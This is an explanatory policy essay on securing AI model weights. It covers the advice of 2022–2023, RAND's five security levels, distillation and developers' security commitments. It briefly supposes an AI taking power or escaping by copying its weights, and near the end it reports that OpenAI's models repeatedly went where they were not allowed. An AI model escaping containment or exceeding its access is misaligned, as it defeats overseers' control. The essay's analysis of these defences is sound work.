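# Securing AI model weights: the advice of 2022–2023 and the spread of capabilities through distillation

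## Model weights and the routes by which AI capabilities spread

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, turns a prompt into an answer through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the fixed values in that arithmetic. They start out more or less random, so the model produces gibberish. Training adjusts them in small steps, over an enormous quantity of text and practice tasks, until the answers become useful. Everything the trained model can do, such as translating a contract or finding a flaw in software, depends on these values. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run or modify the model.

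In 2022 and 2023, AI safety writers and policy researchers urged frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of their time, to guard their weights against theft. They worried that careless or hostile people would copy a dangerous system instead of paying to build one. Capabilities have since spread by other routes, some of which do not involve copying weights.

### Costly to train, cheap to copy

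Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million. The run took about 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or more than three months on 100,000 of them, and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The estimate relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, so the true figure could be quite different. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 to show that a frontier training run costs roughly ten times what it did when OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023.

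The training run that produces the finished model accounts for a minority of the cost of developing it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research and development compute (processing power) at around $5 billion, of which about a tenth went on the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other exploratory work. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they went public, and final runs made up about 23% and 12% of it respectively. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed 29–49% of the cost of developing frontier models to research staff.

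The model card, or technical description, for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released them as downloadable files in July 2026. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* gives the full model's size as about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive and takes about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit internet connection.

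Hyperstack, a cloud company, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for serving Kimi K3 to users. In a discussion on Moonshot AI's download page, commenters guess that the hardware to run it would cost from about $100,000 for a slow improvised cluster to $1.5 million for a standalone one. These are amateur guesses, but even the highest is about a third of one per cent of the Grok 4 estimate.

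### Using a model and holding it

Few users handle the weights directly. They use a model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send prompts and receive outputs while the weights stay on machines the developer controls. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment that averages about three-quarters of a word. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot's API price at launch was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A 750-word answer therefore cost about 1.5 cents.

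A developer that offers a model through an API can log prompts, refuse some of them, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can also refuse service to whole countries. Anthropic offers no commercial access to its Claude models in China, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). People get around such controls by reselling access and opening accounts under false names, but the developer still has rules it can enforce.

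API monitoring and guardrails do little to restrict someone who holds a model's weights, according to Sella Nevo, lead author of *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND. Nevo explained why in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). The holder can run the model independently, without using the monitored API. The holder can also remove guardrails, the refusals that a developer trains into a model, by fine-tuning, which means a modest amount of further training. Nevo counts this among the lessons of 2023, when the weights of Meta's Llama leaked. Nevo considers that leak a minor security failure, since Meta was already giving the model to almost anyone who asked.

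Weights are also hard to take back once someone has them. RAND left openly published models out of its study because securing one copy of the weights achieves nothing when they are already public.

### How a capability leaves its developer

Weight theft means obtaining a copy of a model's weights without the developer's permission, through an intrusion, an insider or a leak. The thief gets the complete model but, according to RAND, still needs computing power to run it and the model's architecture (the layout of the network into which the weights fit), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves. Running the model would also take a few competent engineers, but no training data or training run.

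In an open release, the developer publishes a model's weights for download, usually with documentation and working software. Models released this way are called open-weight. To run one, the recipient needs only chips, either its own or a cloud company's, and some engineering skill. The recipient gets only what the developer chose to publish, which may not be the best model in existence. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, it wrote that the model's overall performance still trailed the strongest proprietary models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

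Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so it does not require the teacher's weights. Suppose a small model keeps getting timetable sums wrong. Its developer asks a stronger model when a train that leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes will arrive. The stronger model explains that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, that an hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and that another 35 minutes makes it 16:15. The developer collects thousands of such worked answers and trains the small model to produce them. The small model can then often solve sums that were not in the collection, such as when a bus that leaves at 9:50 and takes 80 minutes will arrive, because it has learned to break them into steps.

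Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, as Anthropic points out. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also describe the technique as legitimate and useful, but accuse six Chinese companies of abusing it. The dispute is over unauthorised distillation, which uses another company's model against its terms of use. Companies and agencies often call this a "distillation attack".

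A distiller ends up with its own model with some of the teacher's abilities. To get there, it needs a student model capable of learning from the teacher's answers, chips to train and run that student, engineers who know which questions to ask and which answers to discard, and access to the teacher for long enough to collect the answers. This is a good deal more than a weight thief needs, but much less than a developer needs to develop the same abilities from scratch.

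Methods can spread without any model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They range from the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, to small tricks for cleaning data. Such insights are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

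Some methods spread because developers publish them. Moonshot released two of the design changes behind Kimi K3 as papers with code, and in its experiments one of them matched a standard design with 20% less training compute, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Other methods leak, and an important insight may be small enough to pass on in a conversation or read off a screen. The recipient can use it to build better models over successive generations, but doesn't get a model to run immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen training recipe is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out. Someone who lacks these might still sell the recipe.

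It is hard to measure how much AI companies behind the frontier benefit from learning from the leaders. Denain and Wu reasoned that such a company can skip many experiments by reading papers, hearing rumours, training on frontier models' outputs or just knowing that something is possible. It should then spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's does not clearly fit it. With only three companies in the comparison, including OpenAI, Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

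The last route is staff who change employers. Much of a developer's know-how is held by its researchers, engineers and executives, and some of it is recorded nowhere else. A company that hires one of them gains someone who can apply that knowledge and who remembers which approaches failed, but it must still supply the chips, the data and the rest of the team. Nobody can memorise trillions of weights, so this route spreads methods and judgement, whereas an employee who leaves with a copy of the weights has committed weight theft.

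In practice, these routes overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can also use it as a teacher for distillation on their own machines, where no developer monitors the traffic.

### Three questions about the early advice

RAND gave two reasons for concentrating on weights. First, nearly everything that makes a model expensive goes into producing them, so a thief who gets them avoids almost the whole cost. Second, they are easier to defend than the alternatives. A file of several terabytes is hard to move unnoticed, and most people who work with a model never need to read the weights in full. An architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it and far more employees have to know it. This is a sound argument for a developer's security team to start with the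 weights, but it does not establish how much that protects the public if a rival can reach a similar level of ability without them.

There are three ways to ask whether advice centred on preventing weight theft held up once the other routes mattered, and the answers can differ.

Developers' published policies and disclosures are direct evidence of whether they followed the 2022–2023 advice on securing model weights, although companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail.

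Another question is whether the advice achieved its aim of keeping dangerous models from reaching careless or hostile people through theft. The evidence on this is harder to interpret because an undetected theft leaves no public trace. Where no theft took place, the reason may be good security or that no capable attacker tried.

Whether the advice to secure model weights was aimed at the right thing depends on whom one fears. A violent group with no data centre can do nothing with a training recipe, but it might be able to rent enough chips to run a stolen model. A well-funded rival developer already has chips and engineers, so it can use every route, and closing one may only delay it.

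The value of securing weights also depends on the threat. In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo distinguished two concerns. If the concern is which country has the best models, a stolen model loses value as newer ones overtake it, though it might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If the concern is that someone will use a model to do something terrible, the release of a better model elsewhere a few months later makes no difference. In the second case, the risk depends on whether outsiders can obtain any model with the dangerous capability, whoever trained it. A frontier developer could follow every recommendation, have no weights stolen, and still see a comparable capability appear in another developer's open-weight release the following year. Its security would then have delayed the capability's spread, and the advice would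 have to be judged by the value of that delay.

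## What developers were advised to secure in 2022 and 2023

The advice on securing AI began with blog posts by a few people who feared a catastrophe. Within eighteen months, governments and leading developers were issuing versions of it. The advisers broadly agreed that the thieves to worry about were hostile states and careless competitors. They agreed less about what to protect. Some wanted to secure whole organisations and their suppliers, while others focused on the model weights alone.

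### The first warning

In May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared, Jeffrey Ladish of Anthropic's security team and Lennart Heim, who studied AI governance at the research centre GovAI, published *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. They urged AI developers to prepare for attacks by states. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. They thought AGI could cause human extinction if its builders were careless, and they expected fierce competition to build it, in which those who fell behind would be tempted to catch up by hacking.

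Developers were the obvious target. Ladish and Heim added the suppliers of chips, cloud computing and software, since state hackers often reach a well-defended organisation through a vendor, and researchers on AI governance, who might know about systems in development. They did not single out weights, since a thief might equally want source code, a finished language model or the design of an AI chip.

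The advisers thought keeping out ordinary criminals would be difficult but manageable, but keeping out a capable state would be extremely hard because a modern AI system has so many parts an attacker can target. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some need for access to the models. The Linux kernel, one component among many, contains more than 20 million lines of code. People are usually easier to exploit than software. In 2020, attackers who were probably teenagers manipulated a few Twitter employees into giving up their credentials, then took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

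Ladish and Heim listed fairly ordinary measures: up-to-date devices and software, end-to-end encryption, strong multi-factor authentication (proof of identity beyond a password), staff training and background checks. These might well have stopped the teenagers but would not stop a determined state, and the post does not claim they would. Ladish and Heim cared more about early investment than about any particular control, because security is hard to add to a system later. One commenter was more pessimistic, replying that a company probably can't keep out a state without another state's help, and that even the NSA and CIA have not fully managed to keep out moles.

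Few people were doing this work at the time. Anthropic's security team in 2022 had two people, both part-time, according to Ladish's talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024).

### Why careful developers would need a lead

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, explained in three essays why theft would matter so much. He is married to the president of Anthropic and has disclosed this.

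The earliest of these essays, from 2022, is a "nearcast", an attempt to answer strategic questions by supposing that transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake science and the economy) arrives in a world much like today's. An imaginary company, Magma, expects to be able to build such a system within a year. It then has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy one. Deploying the system is dangerous because its goals might turn out to be subtly wrong, and it might then take power from humans. But if Magma holds back, someone less careful may deploy a similar system. Karnofsky wanted Magma to use its head start to make its own AI safe, and then to use that AI defensively, to patch security holes, improve safety methods and detect dangerous systems elsewhere.

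In this scenario, Magma's internal security must stop incautious outsiders from taking the weights or information about how the company trained them. It must also stop Magma's own AI systems from exploiting security holes before anyone knows whether those systems are safe. Some defences serve both purposes. For example, limits on copying the weights hinder thieves, and they also hinder an AI system trying to escape, because it would have to take its weights with it to keep its abilities.

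Karnofsky paired security with selective sharing of information. He argued that Magma should share evidence about the dangers of AI, and ways of reducing them, even with careless rivals, but be much more cautious with anything likely to speed those rivals up. A lot of research helps with safety and also speeds rivals up, so the company would have to decide case by case, and might share some findings only with developers that take safety seriously. Karnofsky advised real companies to start building the necessary capacities at once, including very strong information security, probably tested by red-teaming (having friendly experts attack the system), legal arrangements for sharing information with trusted competitors, and internal rules for holding back exciting new capabilities that might attract careless newcomers.

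In December 2022, Karnofsky compared AI development to a race through a minefield in which a single mine endangers all the runners. He wrote that the training code may be of little use by itself, but the weights are almost all that anyone needs for a working copy. Karnofsky also doubted that the market would protect the weights, because a business normally needs reasonable security against hackers but not necessarily enough to withstand a state set on stealing its intellectual property. He thought the race would be nerve-racking even if a safe system took only 10% more effort than a dangerous one, since some of the many competitors might still not make that effort.

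The third essay, from February 2023, advises AI companies to make their security stronger than commercial incentives require, and to start early because defences good enough for very high-stakes AI could easily take years to build. It also recommends that, besides staff for everyday security, they hire people to experiment with more exotic arrangements that might become necessary later.

Much of the essay is not about theft. Karnofsky thought labs should, by default, put out fewer flashy demonstrations and "breakthrough papers", since hype attracts money and careless competitors. He also thought companies should have a process for deciding whether to publish a result. They should choose employees and investors who would accept decisions that are good for the world but bad for profits, which would reduce the risk that angry staff leak dangerous information. He was sceptical of open-sourcing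 models because it could make safety standards harder to enforce, and he worried that AI might eventually become far more powerful than nuclear weapons.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, Karnofsky named information security as one of four parts of a plan for AI. The others were alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), standards and monitoring, and a successful but careful AI lab. He thought imperfect security was still useful. A state might still steal a well-protected model, but it would have to spend more, take greater risks and wait longer. By the time it succeeded, the developer might have a better model. Karnofsky thought a delay of a few months could be very valuable because he expected powerful AI to do a great deal in that time.

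### Companies and governments adopt the advice

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, published in July 2023, called for governments and developers to protect advanced models, their weights and "the research that feeds into them" to a standard far above normal commercial practice. Its main proposal was two-party control, which banks and manufacturers already used in various forms. Under this rule, no employee has standing access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access asks a colleague for it, gives a business reason and gets in for a limited time. An attacker who tricks or bribes one employee therefore still has to get past another. Anthropic wanted the rule to cover every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying a frontier model, and argued that even small companies could afford it.

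Anthropic also recommended two standards for writing software securely: the Secure Software Development Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, and SLSA, a scheme for checking where software components come from. Together they would provide a chain of custody from a deployed model back to the company that developed it. Anthropic proposed that the US government require such practices from the AI and cloud companies it buys from, and later perhaps from everyone. It also proposed that the government treat AI almost as critical infrastructure, like banking, with companies and agencies sharing information about attackers. Anthropic said it was still implementing these measures, so the post is a statement of intent as well as advice.

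That same month, several companies made eight voluntary commitments, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). One was to protect unreleased model weights as core intellectual property by limiting access to people whose jobs require it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and storing and working with the weights in a suitably secure environment. The text focuses on insiders and cyberattacks. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* adds that senior US officials, including the head of the National Security Agency, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models.

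The commitment applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so it did not cover the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A company could keep the commitment while guarding its current products poorly, though it would have had little commercial reason to do so.

RAND's interim report of October 2023, by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and three colleagues, was a preview, about ten pages long, of the full study published in 2024. It dealt only with securing weights. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, it identified about 40 ways of attacking a developer to get its weights, including entering a building without permission, using stolen credentials and compromising a supplier. Nevo and his colleagues stressed that attackers already used these methods. Nevo told VentureBeat that he was not worried about the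 models of the time, but found it plausible that within two years models would matter to national security, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon. Ladish took from the interim report that some of the research needed for the strongest defences might take as long as five years. A developer that waited for a dangerous model before starting could therefore be several years late.

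At least one company gave weights the same priority. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the file that held them. He said Anthropic worried less about losing intellectual property than about powerful technology reaching the wrong people.

Days before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, the British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a much longer list of precautions. It did not endorse any particular combination of them. The chapter on security covers weights, training data, user feedback, prompts, software and internal assessments of a model's capabilities, including unsafe ones. The threats it considers include terrorists, hostile states and recruited insiders. The chapter advises companies to check their suppliers' security, rehearse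 their response to an attack, and keep the ability to restore a system to a known safe state. It also advises them to screen everyone with access, including contractors, according to the risks of the role, and to keep watching for problems throughout a person's employment.

### The argument behind the advice

None of these documents contains the whole case for securing weights. Put together, they rest on five premises:

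1. **Careful developers need a lead.** They need time with the most advanced systems, to test them and make them safe, before less careful people deploy anything comparable.
2. **The weights are nearly all one needs for a cheap working copy.** This was also one of RAND's reasons for concentrating on them.
3. **Theft would hand the lead to the incautious.** People willing to steal a model are unlikely to follow its developer's safety plan, and they can retrain it to remove whatever good behaviour the developer instilled.
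4. **Commercial incentives buy too little security.** A company will pay to keep out criminals, but stopping the best state hackers costs far more. Ladish later guessed that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put any company that paid it at a disadvantage.
5. **Strong security takes years to build.** Developers must therefore begin before their models are dangerous enough to make the effort look necessary.

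If all five hold, developers should spend more on security than profit alone would justify, and they should start early. But securing the weights preserves the lead only if a careless rival who fails to steal them has no other cheap way to get a comparable model. Nobody stated this assumption, and it doesn't follow from the premise that copies are cheap, because a rival who could copy the model with stolen weights may not need them to build something nearly as good.

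Distillation would weaken the premise that a developer loses its lead through theft, because a rival may close much of the gap without stealing the weights. How much this undermines the case for security depends on how good the student model becomes, how long that takes and how much the rival has to spend.

Published methods make training cheaper, which reduces the advantage of stealing a model over training one from scratch. They also help rivals catch up with careful developers, who need to keep their lead. A researcher who changes employers also shortens that lead, but helps only one rival rather than everyone.

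Open-weight releases do the most to undermine the idea that a lead can be protected. If a developer six months behind the frontier publishes its weights, then about six months later anyone with enough chips can run a model like the leaders' current one, however good the leaders' own security is. If the developer is three years behind, the leaders keep their lead, and theft remains the quicker way to get a comparable model.

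None of this weakens the claims about incentives and lead times. It may even make the incentive problem worse, because a company whose competitors can learn from its products, papers and former staff has less to gain commercially from spending heavily to protect its weights file.

Critics made part of this objection at the time. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was "too late" to worry about leaks, since people already knew how to train models and the open-source community was catching up quickly. A Stanford University policy brief, which VentureBeat also quoted, found little evidence at that point that open models added risk beyond that of closed models or existing technology. Clinton agreed that the open models of 2023 did not pose the risks that most worried Anthropic, but he was concerned about later, more capable ones. Falcon's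 objection would defeat the advice only if open models stayed close behind the most capable models as those became dangerous, and in 2023 nobody could be sure that they would.

### What the advice covered besides weights

Several of the authors looked well beyond weights, as this comparison of their advice shows.

| Document | Weights | Methods and publication | Staff and leaks | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
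| Ladish and Heim, May 2022 | Yes, as part of the whole system | Source code and other intellectual property as targets; no advice on publication | Training and background checks | No |
| Karnofsky, 2022 nearcast | Yes, the top priority for secrecy | Selective sharing; internal rules for new capabilities | No specific advice | No |
| Karnofsky, December 2022 | Yes | Selective sharing | No specific advice | No |
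| Karnofsky, February 2023 | Yes | Fewer demonstrations and "breakthrough papers"; scepticism about open-sourcing | Selective hiring, partly to limit leaks | No |
| Anthropic, July 2023 | Yes | Protection for underlying research; no advice on publication | Two-party control | No |
| White House, July 2023 | Yes, for unreleased models above the frontier | Public reports on capabilities and risks; no limit on publishing methods | Insider-threat detection | No |
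| RAND, October 2023 interim report and 2024 final report | Yes, the sole focus | Important, but outside the scope | Staff access as a way to reach the weights | Ambiguous: "mimicry" of weights in scope, misuse of legitimate APIs out |
| UK government, October 2023 | Yes, among many assets | Caution about publishing how developers produced their models | Screening, training and monitoring | In part: "model stealing" and repeated querying |

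Karnofsky went furthest in favoring limits on publication, and the UK government took a milder version of the same position. It warned that detailed public information about how a company produced a model might make similar models easier to build, which could be harmful if they had dangerous capabilities, but it also warned against rules so strict that they made companies opaque. The White House commitments instead ask for public reports on each significant new model. The two aims are compatible if a report describes what a model can do and leaves out how the company built it, but that separation is hard to maintain. Karnofsky expected that information about how powerful AI systems are would often overlap with information about how to produce them.

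The advice on staff mostly concerns disloyal or careless employees. Screening, two-party control and monitoring can make it harder for an employee to copy a file or give away a password, but they don't stop an engineer from resigning and taking know-how to a competitor. Karnofsky's advice to hire people who share the company's caution comes closest to addressing this, because such people might be less willing to join a careless rival, but his concern was leaks.

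### Whether anyone saw distillation coming

Karnofsky, Ladish and Heim, Anthropic and the White House did not treat distillation from a model's outputs as a danger. The UK government came closest to doing so. It advised companies to test their models against several kinds of attack, including "model stealing", security researchers' term for reconstructing or imitating a model, usually by sending it many queries. It also advised them to log what users send to their systems, because some attacks rely on repeated queries and a log can reveal unusual patterns. A company that followed both recommendations would have had the beginnings of a defence against distillation. But the recommendations take up only a few lines of the security chapter, and nothing in it suggests that a competitor might use distillation to catch up with the frontier.

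RAND's position on distillation is less clear. Its final report defined the risk as "theft, copying, or mimicry" of the weights, and a model trained to imitate another could count as mimicry. But the same report set aside the misuse of legitimate APIs as an important problem for others to study, and distillation through an ordinary customer account could count as that too.

Developers regarded the API as part of the protection. In October 2023, OpenAI wrote that it gave outsiders access to its most capable models through an API so that the weights, source code and other sensitive information "remain controlled", as VentureBeat reported. This approach protected the weights but rested on the assumption that releasing the models' answers was harmless.

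Karnofsky's strategy has a similar weakness. He wanted careful developers to deploy safe AI widely, through commercial and even free products, so that good systems would outnumber dangerous ones. But a less careful developer could train a model on the answers from any of these products. In the nearcast, Karnofsky raised the possibility of limiting some products to countries that accept international monitoring of AI, which would also have restricted access to outputs. He meant this as a reward for cooperation, though, and did not discuss what a rival might learn from the answers.

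### The recommendations to be judged

Taken apart, the advice of 2022 and 2023 comes to thirteen recommendations, which could succeed or fail separately:

1. Give access to model weights only to people whose jobs require it, and keep the weights in a secure environment.
2. Require a colleague's approval, a stated reason and a time limit for access to any system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model.
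3. Screen employees and contractors according to their role, train them in security, and run a programme to detect insider threats.
4. Follow recognised standards for secure software development, and hold suppliers to the same level of security.
5. Build defences that can withstand capable states, even where this costs more than commercial interest would justify.
6. Begin that work years before models become dangerous enough to need it.
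7. Contain AI systems whose safety is uncertain, so that they cannot exploit security holes in the developer's own computers.
8. Protect source code, training methods and unpublished research as well as weights.
9. Publish fewer capability breakthroughs, and decide case by case who should receive research that could help careless developers.
10. Choose employees and investors partly to reduce the risk of leaks.
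11. Do not assume that making powerful models as widely available as possible, including by open-sourcing them, is good for society.
12. Test models for resistance to "model stealing", and log what users send so that attacks by repeated querying can come to light.
13. For governments: treat frontier AI much like critical infrastructure, share information about attackers with developers, and make good security a condition of public contracts and, if necessary, of law.

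## How developers' security compared with the advice, 2023 to 2026

Most of the thirteen recommendations name something developers should protect but don't specify how strong the protection should be. A company could fairly claim to guard its weights whether it encrypts its files and trains its staff or keeps the weights in a locked room with no internet connection. *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND's full report of May 2024, provided a common scale for the strength of protection. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and outside experts have since used it to describe security goals or to estimate companies' progress.

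### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. They then listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights and estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each one against an average technology company. They assigned each defence to the lowest security level at which the attack it blocks becomes a realistic threat.

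Some of the 38 attacks are mundane, such as bribing an employee or attacking outdated software. Others are more exotic, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, signals that leak from hardware, or a military takeover of the building. Attackers have already used the vast majority against real targets. Eight are probably beyond criminals and disgruntled employees but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them. The list also includes distillation, so RAND counted imitation as a way of losing a model. Most of the experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible such attacks on AI systems were.

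The five levels correspond to the five classes of attacker, and each includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, a record of every copy, external security reviews |
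| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | Central storage, fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers |

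SL2 consists mostly of good ordinary practice, and RAND's main concern is that the company apply it everywhere. Putting all copies of the weights on a few monitored machines is also critical, because many of the later controls depend on it. But RAND warned that SL2 does not deal with insiders, who are among the biggest risks to a company at that level.

At SL3, the company assumes that an attacker may already be inside. Researchers seldom need to read the weights directly, so the company can have them work through a small, carefully checked program that runs tests and returns the scores but does not release the weights file. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, while SL4 requires four and SL5 eight.

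From SL4 upwards, the company no longer relies on software alone to protect the most critical points. Confidential computing, for example, uses special chip features to protect data while the chip is processing it, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the right next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Limiting how fast data can leave the hardware slows theft. At one megabyte a second, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 18 days instead of a few hours, giving the security team much longer to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hamper legitimate users.

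RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. An SL5 developer would cut its stored weights off from the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. Protecting those copies would require specialised hardware that had not yet been developed.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but they disagreed deeply about defending against states. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND also did not say which level a given model needs, and it presented its lists of measures as a starting point for security teams, not as a certification standard. "SL4" is therefore useful shorthand for a goal, but two competent reviewers could disagree about whether a company had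 reached it.

### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, eight months before RAND's scale appeared. The policy ties protective measures to a model's capabilities through a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each ASL has a deployment standard, which covers misuse by customers, and a security standard, which covers theft. Anthropic describes ASL-2 security as a defence against opportunistic attempts to steal the weights, and ASL-3 security as suitable against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. These aims are close to RAND's SL2 and SL3.

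In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of the security controls it planned for ASL-3, many of them already in place. The list follows the early advice closely. Access to the weights would require two-party control, which Anthropic had recommended to the whole industry in 2023, and a hardware security key. Researchers would get tools that did not give them direct access to the weights. The company would scan software from outside suppliers, sweep its premises for listening devices and plant fake model weights to detect attempted theft. Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding, but they are unusually specific for a company writing about its own defences.

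The standard took effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents this as a precaution, because the company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require ASL-3 but could no longer comfortably rule it out. The decision matches recommendation 6, which was to start before the danger is certain.

About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the standard. Its previous wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A revision dated 14 May excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it meant that a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of RAND's SL3. RAND had put insiders and criminal syndicates together in SL3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, and its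 experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. The new wording may have been a more honest account of what Anthropic's controls could do, but it also made the standard easier to meet shortly before the company had to meet it.

A larger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy after more than two years. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund call this the most significant update so far. The old policy set out the protections needed at each capability level to keep risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not provide them. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

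Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, recommends security measures for the industry that can differ widely from Anthropic's own plans. For AI that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of biological or chemical weapon, it recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of possible misuse, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. For AI that can automate the work of large research teams, the policy again recommends about SL4 for the industry. Anthropic's own plan for such AI includes "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented levels of security, which it had launched by April 2026. It also plans to log all critical development work so that AI can search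 the records for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by employees.

The industry recommendation of SL4 for automated research is in tension with Anthropic's stated goal there, which is that nobody, not even people backed by the most capable states, should become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. RAND defines SL4 as stopping most of those states' standard operations, but not the few they give top priority. Stealing a model that could automate research would be an obvious candidate for top priority.

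### Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's commitments

Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and adopted RAND's scale in a February 2025 revision. The revision recommended roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. The company added that one developer's security does much less for society if other developers do not match it. These are the levels the company thinks appropriate once a model crosses a threshold, so we cannot infer from them how it protects its weights today.

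OpenAI has used RAND's terms less. It issued a trial version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The framework distinguishes High from Critical capabilities. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High-capability model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A Critical-capability model also needs safeguards during development. An internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

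In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) published an update on its voluntary commitments for an international AI summit in Paris. It listed strict access controls, internal and external penetration testing (hiring people to try to break in) and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI said these measures were meant to protect training environments and "high value algorithmic secrets". Like the early advisers who wanted to protect source code and research, it was concerned with more than weights. RAND includes external reviews and bug bounties at SL2.

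By 2026 the law had begun to require documents like these. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, the company commits to ensuring "adequate cybersecurity protection" for the models that European law covers. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework includes encrypting unreleased model weights in transit, and that OpenAI's controls follow ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II is an auditor's report on whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Banks and software companies routinely ask their suppliers for both. Both are useful, but neither tests whether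 a company could withstand an attack by a determined state.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, deals mostly with the danger from the models themselves rather than with theft. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI introduced these measures after a year in which its own models had repeatedly gone where they were not allowed. The measures may also hinder theft, since it is harder to smuggle a large file out of a training system with no route to the internet.

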